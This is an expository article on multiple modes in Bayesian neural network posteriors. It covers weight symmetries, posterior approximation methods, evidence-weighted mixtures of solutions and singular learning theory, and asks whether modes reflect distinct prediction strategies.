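# Multiple modes in neural network posteriors, and whether they are different decision strategies

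## Bayesian neural networks, posterior modes and prediction strategies

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight. The Bayesian approach, which David MacKay and Radford Neal first developed for neural networks in the 1990s, gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the training data and how plausible it was beforehand. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe the posterior of a large network as highly multi-modal, meaning that it has many modes, or separate regions of high probability density.

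Modes matter in practice because networks from different modes may make different predictions on new inputs, and the average of their predictions can be more accurate and less overconfident than those of any single network. Some researchers also suggest that networks from different modes use different decision strategies, so that one group might recognise a horse by its shape and another by the grass behind it. Counting modes cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how the networks behave.

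### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Let $\theta$ stand for the full list of weights and $D$ for the training data, a set of inputs $x_n$ with labels $y_n$. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the distribution over weights before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the observed labels, which for independent examples is the product of the probabilities $p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)$. Bayes' rule combines the two:

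$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The denominator is the Bayesian evidence, the likelihood averaged over the prior. It makes the posterior integrate to one. The evidence is an integral over all the weights at once, so nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size.

To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, the Bayesian method averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. This is the predictive average, and in practice a finite number $S$ of posterior samples $\theta^{(s)}$ stands in for the integral:

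$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta^{(s)}).$$

Suppose that 60 of 100 sampled networks label an image "horse" with near certainty and the other 40 label it "zebra" with equal certainty. Their average probability for "horse" is about 0.6. The average would be the same if all 100 networks gave "horse" a probability of 0.6, so one cannot tell from the average alone whether the samples disagree, let alone why.

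Ordinary training fits into the same scheme. It usually minimises a loss made of two parts, a sum of errors on the training examples and a penalty on large weights known as weight decay:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains the correspondence. The first term is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. The second is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight. Their sum is the negative logarithm of the posterior, again up to a constant, so $\exp(-L(\theta))$ is proportional to the posterior density and a lower loss means a higher density. Many training programs average the errors over the $N$ examples instead of summing them. The prior's $\lambda$ is then $N$ times the weight-decay coefficient.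 For example, a coefficient of 0.0005 with 50,000 examples corresponds to $\lambda=25$, or a prior standard deviation of 0.2 per weight.

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the weight setting with the highest posterior density. Training a large network rarely guarantees finding it, because gradient descent starts from random weights and at best reaches a local minimum of the loss, which is a local maximum of the posterior. The literature on Bayesian networks generally uses "MAP estimate" for any such local maximum. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude form of Bayesian inference that replaces the whole posterior with a single point.

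### Modes and probability mass

A mode is a region of weight space where the posterior density is locally high. Many papers use the word loosely for wherever a training run ends, without checking that the density falls off in every direction. The distinction matters for a network with millions of weights, because the density may be flat or still rising in some directions when training stops.

A region of high density can have low probability, because probability is density multiplied by volume, and in many dimensions there is very little volume near any one point. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) illustrates this with a box around the mode, surrounded by boxes of the same size. In $D$ dimensions the central box has $3^D-1$ neighbours, so it has $1/3^D$ of the total volume, which is 1/3 in one dimension, 1/9 in two and 1/27 in three. Density is highest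 near the mode, but most of the volume is far from it, so most of the probability is in an intermediate region called the typical set.

The effect is easy to calculate for a Gaussian distribution with unit variance in each of $D$ dimensions. Its density falls with the distance $r$ from the centre as $e^{-r^2/2}$, while the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows as $r^{D-1}$. The probability of landing in the shell is proportional to the product of the two, which peaks at $r=\sqrt{D-1}$. For $D=30$ the peak is at about 5.4, where the density is roughly one two-millionth of its value at the centre. For a million dimensions it is at about 1,000. *Bayesian inference* (2024), which includes a simulation of 100,000 random vectors in 30 dimensions, concludes that the mode of a high-dimensional distribution is likely to be very unlike a random draw from it.

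The height of a peak is therefore a poor guide to its share of the posterior probability. Take two Gaussian peaks in 100 dimensions, one 10 percent wider than the other in every direction. The wider peak has $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, times the volume, so it can be thousands of times lower and still hold more probability. Height also depends on the choice of coordinates. Betancourt points out that a change of parameters rescales density and volume in opposite ways. The typical set stays the same, but the location of the highest density can move. A trained network with very low loss can therefore help locate a region of the posterior, but it may be quite unrepresentative of the samples around it.

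### Weights, functions and prediction strategies

Two networks can have different weights and compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the outputs. These separate points in weight space are functionally equivalent, meaning that they correspond to a single point in function space, the space of input-output maps. Such copies can multiply the number of modes without adding anything to the predictive average. Wilson and Izmailov point out that a second high-density setting also contributes little if its function is merely similar to the first one's.

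Networks can also compute different functions while following much the same rule. Two classifiers that both respond to an animal's shape will still classify some blurred or half-hidden animals differently. Distinguishing such cases from a difference in rule requires examining how the outputs respond to changes in the input. A prediction strategy is a rule for how the output depends on particular features of the input. Two strategies differ if they predict different outputs after a specified change to the input, such as removing the background.

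*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition close to this one. It assumes that a set of independent hidden variables, such as shape and background, generates each image. An intervention resets one variable and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to the intervention if its loss, averaged over the new values, does not rise. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same set of interventions. Despite its name, the definition refers only to performance on altered inputs, not to what happens inside the network. It is also somewhat coarse, because it puts two networks that both depend on the background in the same class even if one depends on it heavily and the other slightly. And it is only as informative as the list of interventions.

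Networks with different strategies always differ in function, at least on the altered inputs, but networks can differ in function and still share a strategy. They can also share a strategy while differing in internal computation, since two networks might carry out different calculations and return the same answer to every input.

An image classifier that labels horses shows how the definition works. Suppose that many of the horse photographs in the training data carry a watermark, and compare a rule that uses the animal with a rule that uses the watermark:

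| Image | Output if the rule uses the animal | Output if the rule uses the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with watermark | horse | horse |
| Horse without watermark | horse | not horse |
| Car with watermark | not horse | horse |
| Car without watermark | not horse | not horse |

Both rules get a perfect score on a test set with only the first and last kinds of image. The two middle rows form a diagnostic set, meaning test examples built so that different strategies give different answers.

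The example is close to a real case. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both classifiers had excellent test accuracy on horses. The researchers computed attribution maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output weakened significantly and the network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of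 a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they directly test what the output depends on. But the comparison is between two kinds of classifier, so it isn't evidence about two modes of one network's posterior. It also shows that real strategies are more mixed than the ones in the table. Most of the horse pictures had no tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that in other pictures the Fisher vector classifier responded to horses and riders or to the wooden hurdles of a riding course.

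Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to a varying share of the zebra pictures. With a quarter of the zebras marked in training, accuracy on clean and watermarked test images differed by only 3.6 percentage points, although the watermark was already among the most influential parts of the image in attribution maps. In the most extreme case, a network scored 100 percent on the watermarked test set and 50 percent on the clean one, where it labelled every animal a horse. Networks can therefore depend on a feature to different degrees, and ordinary accuracy may barely reflect that dependence until it is nearly complete.

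### Methods for approximating the posterior

The exact posterior cannot be computed in practice, so every study of its modes relies on an approximation, and several common approximations can represent only one mode.

The Laplace approximation, MC dropout and SWAG all draw samples from around a single solution. The Laplace approximation measures the curvature of the loss at a trained network's weights and centres a Gaussian there, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. MC dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) introduced in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, draws samples by randomly switching off some of a trained network's units at each prediction. Whether this counts as Bayesian inference is disputed, and *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) cites unfavourable comparisons with more exact posteriors. SWAG (stochastic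 weight averaging-Gaussian) continues training after the network has converged, records the weights along the way, and fits a Gaussian to them. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019), which proposed SWAG, reports that the Gaussian fits well within one basin, roughly a region where the loss does not rise appreciably along a straight line between any two weight settings.

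A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts, whose predictions the user averages. It can cover as many modes as it has members, with one point in each. MultiSWAG, from Wilson and Izmailov, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each member and gives the $K$ Gaussians equal weight:

$$q(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal N(\theta;\hat\theta_k,\hat\Sigma_k).$$

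Wilson and Izmailov found that ensembles with added local structure outperformed plain ensembles on heavily corrupted images. However, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested both kinds on image, text and molecular data. They found that plain ensembles of 10 or 20 networks generally matched or beat those with added local structure on data like the training data. The added structure helped somewhat on unfamiliar data, but often worsened results on familiar data.

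Markov chain sampling moves through weight space in random steps. The step rule leaves the posterior unchanged, so a long enough chain visits each region in proportion to its probability. In principle one chain can cover many modes, but in practice it may never leave the region where it started. In *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that sampling now requires about as much computation as the training that precedes it, provided that many chains run in parallel from separately trained networks. Whether the chains cover several modes then depends largely on where they start.

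Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble counts as a posterior approximation. Wilson and Izmailov argue that it does, because it captures the functional variety needed for the predictive average. Sommer and Rügamer accept it as a valid approximation only in special cases. The stricter view seems safer for questions about strategies. An ensemble gives each member equal weight regardless of the probability mass around it, so if three in ten members use a strategy, that fraction estimates how often training finds the strategy and may be far from its posterior probability.

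*Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues, 2022) refers to the "decision-making strategies" of individual posterior samples, and related work treats modes as prototypical strategies. These descriptions combine the question of whether the posterior has several modes, not counting copies of the same function, with the question of whether networks from different modes respond differently when a particular feature of the input changes. Several modes could share one strategy, and a single connected region of low loss could contain networks with different strategies.

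## Weight symmetries: many settings, one function

Most of the modes in a neural network's posterior are copies of one another. They arise from weight symmetries, changes to the weights that leave the output the same for every input. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the most general one, swapping hidden units, in 1990. Within a few years, other researchers worked out the additional symmetries that come from particular activation functions.

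### Swapping units and flipping signs

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units. Unit $i$ multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights $w_i$, adds a constant $b_i$ called the bias, and applies an activation function $\phi$ to the total. The network multiplies each result by an outgoing weight $v_i$ and adds them up:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\phi(w_i^\top x+b_i).$$

Swapping two units, with their weights and biases, only reorders the terms of this sum. $N$ units have $N!$ possible orders, so $N!$ settings of the weights compute the same function.

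The activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, adds a second symmetry because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight therefore has no effect:

$$(-v_i)\tanh(-w_i^\top x-b_i)=v_i\tanh(w_i^\top x+b_i).$$

Each of the $N$ units can have either sign independently, which gives $2^N$ combinations. Each combination can go with any of the $N!$ orderings, so the total is $2^N N!$. This is $4\times 2=8$ for two units and $1{,}024\times 3{,}628{,}800=3{,}715{,}891{,}200$ for ten.

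The counts for separate layers multiply. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives about $1.31\times10^{254}$ equivalent settings for one layer of 128 tanh units and $2.58\times10^{54}$ for three layers of 16. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) gives around $10^{6000}$ from permutations alone for ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. These figures assume that no two units in a layer are identical, since swapping identical units leaves the weights unchanged.

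### Why the copies are equally probable

The likelihood depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so it is the same for every copy. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and equal variances depends only on the sum of the squared weights, which swaps and sign flips don't change. The posterior density is therefore the same at every copy. Swaps and sign flips also preserve volume, so the region around each copy holds the same probability mass.

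Wiese and colleagues use this to simplify the predictive average. They divide weight space into $K$ regions, one for each combination of swaps and flips, so that each region contains one copy of every function. Apart from a negligible set of borderline cases, the average over the whole space is $K$ times the integral over any one region $S_1$:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)\approx K\int_{S_1}p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

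A sampler therefore needs to cover only a fraction $1/K$ of the posterior. It can move between regions, because a sample from any region gives the same predictions as its copy in $S_1$.

Laurent and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary training, where their "posterior" is the distribution of training endpoints. Permuting the units in a layer does not change the probability of the random starting weights, and gradient descent from a permuted start leads to the same endpoint with its units permuted. A training run is therefore equally likely to end at any permuted copy of a given endpoint. This makes distance in weight space poor evidence that two members of a deep ensemble compute different functions.

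### Rescaling in ReLU networks

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. It has no sign-flip symmetry, but it satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Because $\alpha$ can take any positive value, the equivalent settings form a continuous curve rather than separate points.

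The density of a Gaussian prior varies along this curve. For example, the output of the network $f(x)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$, with positive weights $a$ and $c$, depends only on the product $ac$, so the settings in this table all fit the data equally well. The last column assumes a prior variance of one.

| $a$ | $c$ | $ac$ | $a^2+c^2$ | Prior density relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
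| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 17 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 64.25 | $6\times10^{-13}$ |

In general, for a fixed product $ac$, the prior density is highest when the two weights are equal, because $(a-c)^2\ge 0$ implies $a^2+c^2\ge 2ac$, with equality only when $a=c$. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality to show that a Gaussian prior breaks the rescaling symmetry but preserves sign flips. The prior also preserves permutations, unless it gives different variances to different units in a layer.

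The prior turns a curve of equal density into a ridge with one peak. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, concludes that with unlimited data the posterior of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no spare units shrinks to $N!$ equally weighted points. These points are permuted copies of the balanced network, so their weights differ but their predictions are identical. The conclusion about predictions holds, but if the prior stays fixed, only the posterior's peaks converge to these points. The posterior remains spread along each ridge because the likelihood is constant there, however much data there is. In the two-weight example, even if the data fix $ac$ at exactly 4, $a$ still varies by about a quarter on either side of 2.

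Trained networks often stop short of the balanced point too. Laurent and colleagues prove that a ReLU network has exactly one rescaling that minimises the sum of its squared weights, excluding biases. They calculated this minimum for small digit classifiers with 392 parameters and found that training with weight decay had not reached it. Two trained networks can therefore differ only in how their weights are scaled.

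Such differences can distort a comparison between modes. The Laplace approximation estimates the Bayesian evidence, and many users choose the prior's $\lambda$ by maximising this estimate. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that rescaling the network changes the estimate, the chosen $\lambda$ and the resulting uncertainty. With plenty of data, their formula for the two-weight network gives roughly $\lambda=1/(a^2+c^2)$. This is 0.125 for weights of 2 and 2 but 0.059 for weights of 4 and 1, although the function is the same. To fix this, they rescale every network to a standard form before fitting the approximation.

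### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have much larger continuous symmetries. Their attention layers combine information from different tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer has several attention heads, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, $W^Q$ and $W^K$, determine how much information passes from one token to another, while the value and output matrices determine what that information is. The layer adds up the results from its heads, so swapping heads leaves the network's function unchanged, just as swapping hidden units does.

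Without position information, the score for a pair of tokens $x_m$ and $x_n$, written as row vectors, is

$$x_m W^Q (W^K)^\top x_n^\top .$$

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product $W^Q(W^K)^\top$. For any invertible matrix $U$, replacing $W^Q$ with $W^QU^\top$ and $W^K$ with $W^KU^{-1}$ leaves this product unchanged because $U$ cancels. A second invertible matrix cancels in the same way between the value and output matrices.

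Earlier work showed that basic attention layers have no other symmetries, except at unusual settings such as two heads with the same query-key product. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, extended the analysis to layers that take account of token positions. Sinusoidal encodings add a fixed vector to each token before it enters the layer, which does not change the symmetries. Rotary encodings, which many recent language models use, rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. This places a rotation between $W^Q$ and $W^K$, so $U$ cancels only if it consists of two-by-two blocks that each rotate and scale. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number of free values in $U$ falls from 4,096 to 64. Rotary encodings do not affect the freedom between the value and output matrices.

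Tran and colleagues do not consider priors, but a Gaussian prior depends on the sum of the squared weights. Stretching a matrix changes that sum and rotating it does not, so the prior breaks the stretching part of the symmetry and preserves the rotations. Kobialka and colleagues describe the same rotations in a simple linear network. Each mode in a transformer's posterior is therefore part of a continuous family of equally probable settings, so counting isolated peaks makes little sense.

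### Removing the copies

Before counting or comparing modes, one must deal with the copies. The simplest way is to put the units of each layer in a standard order. In 2017, Pourzanjani and colleagues proposed ordering them by their biases. Many modern layers have no biases, so Laurent and colleagues order units by their first incoming weight and also rescale each unit's weights to a standard length.

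Removing the symmetries changed one of their results. They measured how far samples from several approximation methods were from 1,000 separately trained ResNet-18 networks, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Among the methods that cover a single mode, MC dropout came closest before they removed the symmetries. Afterwards the Laplace approximation came closest and MC dropout was third.

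Ordering units by a single number, such as the bias, can also create false modes. If two units have nearly equal biases but very different incoming weights, small variations between samples will change which unit comes first, and the sorted samples will form two clusters where there was only one.

Another approach is to use a prior that excludes the copies. *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yallup, Handley and colleagues, 2022) splits the matrix of incoming weights into a symmetric part, $(W+W^\top)/2$, and a skew part, $(W-W^\top)/2$. The prior allows only matrices whose symmetric part is positive definite and whose skew part follows a fixed sign convention. The first condition means that the matrix turns every input by less than 90 degrees. In a network with two hidden units, trained on a noisy version of the XOR problem, these restrictions reduced the number of prominent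 modes from 14 to 2.

This constraint applies directly only to layers with as many units as inputs, and it removes some functions along with the copies. For example, if two units have incoming weights $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, none of the eight weight matrices made by reordering the units and flipping their signs has a positive definite symmetric part. The constrained prior therefore excludes every copy of that network. A fall in the number of modes under this prior does not prove that all the missing modes were duplicates.

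Wiese and colleagues instead align the units of tanh networks after sampling, using a method that adapts to the samples. They treat each unit's weights and bias as a point in space and look for a plane through the origin that is as far as possible from the points. Flipping the signs of all the units on one side of the plane removes the sign symmetry. They then compare each unit with its nearest neighbours across all the samples and assign each unit in a network a different position in the layer.

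They tried this on a network with three hidden units. A single mode remained on one dataset, and three remained on another, where they computed visibly different functions. They present the method as a proof of concept, and three units is a very small test. Matching units also helps lower the barriers between separately trained networks, and researchers have applied it to much larger models for that purpose.

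The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that some researchers have built networks without these symmetries, and others have removed permutations to compare the results of different samplers directly.

Permuted copies now seem less of a problem for samplers than they once did. Rügamer shows that a Markov chain moving in small, smooth steps will almost surely stay in the copy where it began. The widely used No-U-Turn Sampler doesn't strictly meet the conditions of the proof, but in tests on small ReLU networks it averaged less than one switch between copies per chain. Chains with different starting points will usually be in different copies, however, so pooling their samples can make one function look like many modes. Spare units add another complication, because several units can replace one and split its output in a continuous range of proportions.

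Copies cannot differ in strategy, so the number of modes does not show how many strategies there are unless copies are excluded. A network with ten tanh units could have 3,715,891,200 modes that all compute the same function. Several functions may still remain after copies are excluded, as in the three-unit network. Laurent and colleagues also compared pairs of their 1,000 ResNet-18 networks by their predictions on the test images, which are identical for copies. They found no sign that any two networks computed nearly the same function.

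## Different functions that fit the same data, and how the posterior weighs them

Modes that are not copies of each other can represent different functions that fit the same training data about equally well. Each function's contribution to the predictive average depends on the Bayesian evidence for its region of weight space, and the relative contributions can change abruptly as the training set grows.

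### Two solutions in a network with nine parameters

Yallup and colleagues, who reduced 14 prominent modes to 2 by excluding copies, used a network small enough to analyse almost completely. Its task is noisy XOR, in which points near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the label 1, and points near (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the label 0. The 220 training points are split unevenly among these four centres (30, 100, 10 and 80), with enough Gaussian noise to make the groups overlap. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, giving six weights and three biases. Each of these nine parameters has a uniform prior between −5 and 5.

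The researchers computed the posterior by nested sampling, which estimates the evidence directly. The algorithm starts with 1,000 weight settings drawn from the prior. At each step it replaces the setting with the lowest likelihood with a new one of higher likelihood. Each step shrinks the remaining prior volume by about a thousandth, so the algorithm can add up likelihood times volume to estimate the evidence. The set holds settings from separate peaks at the same time, so the algorithm can also estimate the evidence for each peak. The computation required limits the method to roughly 1,000 parameters.

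A mode counted as prominent if its evidence was more than a thousandth of the largest. Such a mode should supply at least about one in every 1,000 posterior samples. Excluding the copies did not visibly change the network's average predictions.

Two hidden units can solve XOR in two ways. Each unit divides the plane along a line, and the two lines enclose a strip. In the first solution, the strip runs through the two centres labelled 1, and the network outputs 1 inside it and 0 outside. In the second, the strip runs through the two centres labelled 0, and the outputs are reversed. Both solutions classify all four centres correctly, but at (0, 0), where the strips cross, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The two remaining modes may well correspond to these two solutions, although the geometry alone does not prove it.

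Two functions with eight copies each would give 16 modes, not 14. The limits of the prior could explain the difference. The hidden units use the sigmoid function $\sigma$, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, which satisfies

$$v\,\sigma(z)=v-v\,\sigma(-z).$$

Flipping a unit's signs preserves the function only if the output bias also rises by $v$. If $v$ is 4 and the bias is 2, the copy needs a bias of 6, which the prior rules out. Each sign combination has two modes, one for each ordering of the units, so losing one of a function's four combinations reduces the total from 16 to 14. The sampler could also have merged two pairs of modes or missed some. The count is consistent with two functions, but the different predictions of the two remaining modes are stronger evidence.

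Yallup and colleagues compared the two modes on the training data and on ten new sets of points with the same proportions and fresh noise. The mode that fitted the training data better also contained the highest posterior density. On the new points, it did worse than the full posterior average, while the other mode did better. The modes also had different decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes. Combining the modes produced a boundary that no single network of this size could have.

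Yallup and colleagues expect larger networks to have more competing solutions, but an experiment with nine parameters cannot establish that. The mode with the worse training fit predicts new points better on this dataset, but such modes have no general tendency to do so.

### When predictions have several peaks

Several modes in weight space need not produce several peaks in the prediction for a given input. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) simplified a ReLU network with one hidden layer so that they could calculate the distribution of predictions exactly. The output weights kept a continuous Gaussian prior, but the hidden-layer weights could take only 200,000 settings, drawn at random from a Gaussian.

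With the hidden layer fixed, the network is a linear regression on the outputs of its hidden units. Its prediction for a new input is then a Gaussian whose mean $\mu_j$ and variance $s_j^2$ have exact formulas. The full prediction is a weighted sum over the $J$ possible hidden layers $\Theta_j$:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(y^*;\mu_j,s_j^2),\qquad \pi_j=\frac{p(D\mid\Theta_j)}{\sum_k p(D\mid\Theta_k)} .$$

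Here $p(D\mid\Theta_j)$ is the likelihood averaged over the output weights. Fisher and Marzouk set the number of inputs $d$ to 10, 100 or 1,000, and varied the number of hidden units $p$ and the number of training examples $n$ between half of $d$ and twice $d$. They counted the hidden layers whose weight $\pi_j$ exceeded one in a million.

With 10 inputs, up to 98 percent of the hidden layers passed this threshold. With more inputs and $n$ close to $p$, often only one did, and the prediction had a single peak. The number that pass depends on how well random hidden layers can fit the data. With many more hidden units than examples, the output weights can do most of the fitting, so many hidden layers have high evidence. With many more examples than hidden units, no random hidden layer fits well, and many fit about equally badly. Near $n=p$, one or a few usually fit much better than the rest.

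The threshold is low, since 200,000 equal shares would each be five in a million. Having many components also doesn't guarantee many peaks. Two Gaussians with equal weights and variances form one peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Still, most of the predictions that Fisher and Marzouk plotted had several distinct peaks.

The single peak near $n=p$ was an artefact of drawing hidden layers at random. In a second experiment, the researchers constructed 1,000 hidden layers with identical evidence, close to what they conjecture is the maximum, without swapping or rescaling units. For example, one can change how negative a ReLU unit's input is on the training examples without affecting the fit, although the unit may then respond differently to a new example. The networks had the same training error but often made clearly different predictions, even when $n$ equalled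 $p$.

In this experiment, the predictions did not become more certain when $n$, $p$ and $d$ grew in proportion. When $n$ was 0.7 times $d$, their variance increased. More data may therefore not narrow the posterior to one function if the network grows along with the data.

The setup has two limits. The second prior includes only hand-built solutions, so the setup shows that such solutions exist, but not how much mass they would have under an ordinary Gaussian prior. A continuous prior might also fill the gaps between the peaks and leave one broad peak. Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge this but point out that an approximation around one solution would still be overconfident. They also leave open whether their solutions lie in a single basin once the symmetries are removed.

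### Evidence as the weight of a region

The weighted sum in this model is a special case of a general rule. Divide weight space into regions $R_1,\dots,R_K$, each around one mode. The evidence for a region is the part of the evidence integral that comes from it:

$$Z_k=\int_{R_k}p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

These parts add up to $p(D)$, so the posterior probability of a region is its share of the total, and the predictive average is a mixture with those shares as weights:

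$$\pi_k=\frac{Z_k}{\sum_j Z_j},\qquad p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,p(y^*\mid x^*,D,R_k).$$

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same decomposition and refers to the regions as phases.

The evidence for a region depends on how well its networks fit and on how much of the prior they occupy. Suppose that the best log-likelihood is −90 in region A and −93 in region B. Suppose also that the settings that fit about this well fill a fraction $e^{-12}$ of the prior in region A and $e^{-7}$ in region B. The log-evidence is then about −102 for A and −100 for B. A gap of 2 means that B has $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the evidence of A, so the shares are

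$$\pi_B=\frac{e^2}{e^2+1}\approx0.88,\qquad \pi_A\approx0.12 .$$

Region B has most of the posterior probability, even though its best network fits the data less well than A's. If networks in B give a new image a 90 percent chance of being a horse and networks in A give it a 20 percent chance, the posterior predictive average is 82 percent. A deep ensemble with one member from each region would give 55 percent.

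The shares depend on the exponential of the gap, so they quickly become lopsided as the gap grows. A gap of 7 leaves the weaker region with less than a thousandth of the probability, about the cutoff for a prominent mode in the XOR study. If every function has the same number of copies, the copies do not affect the shares.

### Free energy and effective complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, approximates the evidence for a region from the shape of the loss around the region's best point. The theory works with the free energy $F=-\log Z$, so a lower free energy means more posterior probability. For a large number of examples $n$,

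$$F\approx n\ell+\lambda\log n .$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss per training example at the best point, excluding the weight-decay penalty, and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, a measure of effective complexity. When $\lambda$ describes one region rather than the whole model, researchers call it the local learning coefficient.

The formula follows from a short argument about volume. If a weight setting has an average loss $\varepsilon$ above the minimum, its likelihood is $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ times the likelihood at the minimum, so only settings with excess loss of about $1/n$ or less contribute much to the evidence. The volume of settings with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, which gives $n^{-\lambda}$ for $\varepsilon=1/n$. The evidence is then about $e^{-n\ell}\,n^{-\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm is the formula above.

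A larger $\lambda$ means that good settings become rare more quickly as the required accuracy rises. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides their volume by $2^{\lambda}$, so Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, interpret $\lambda$ as the number of bits it takes to specify a setting with half the excess loss. Some simple loss functions of two parameters $a$ and $b$ show how it works:

| Excess loss | Settings with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ |
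|---|---|---|
| $a^2+b^2$ | a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| $a^2$ | a strip with width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 1/2 |
| $a^2b^2$ | a cross along both axes, with area roughly proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1/2 |

When the loss rises in every direction like a sum of squares, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the cross, where $\lambda$ is 1/2, less than half the number of parameters, even though both parameters affect the loss at most points. The ReLU network $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$ also has a $\lambda$ of 1/2, because the data determine only the product $ac$.

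*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that the free energy exactly equals the average total loss over the posterior plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior, which measures how much the data have narrowed down the weights. In these terms, the penalty arises because a complex solution needs more precise weights than a simple one with the same fit, which raises its free energy.

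### Switches between solutions as data grow

The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only as its logarithm. A simple but less accurate solution can therefore have most of the probability when data are scarce and lose it when they are plentiful. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.02 and a $\lambda$ of 5, and a complex one with a loss of 0.01 and a $\lambda$ of 20. Their free energies are equal when

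$$0.02n+5\log n=0.01n+20\log n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{n}{\log n}=1{,}500,$$

which gives $n\approx14{,}360$.

| Training examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Share of the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.5 | 148.2 | nearly 1 |
| 10,000 | 246.1 | 284.2 | nearly 1 |
| 14,000 | 327.7 | 330.9 | 0.96 |
| 14,360 | 335.1 | 335.0 | 0.50 |
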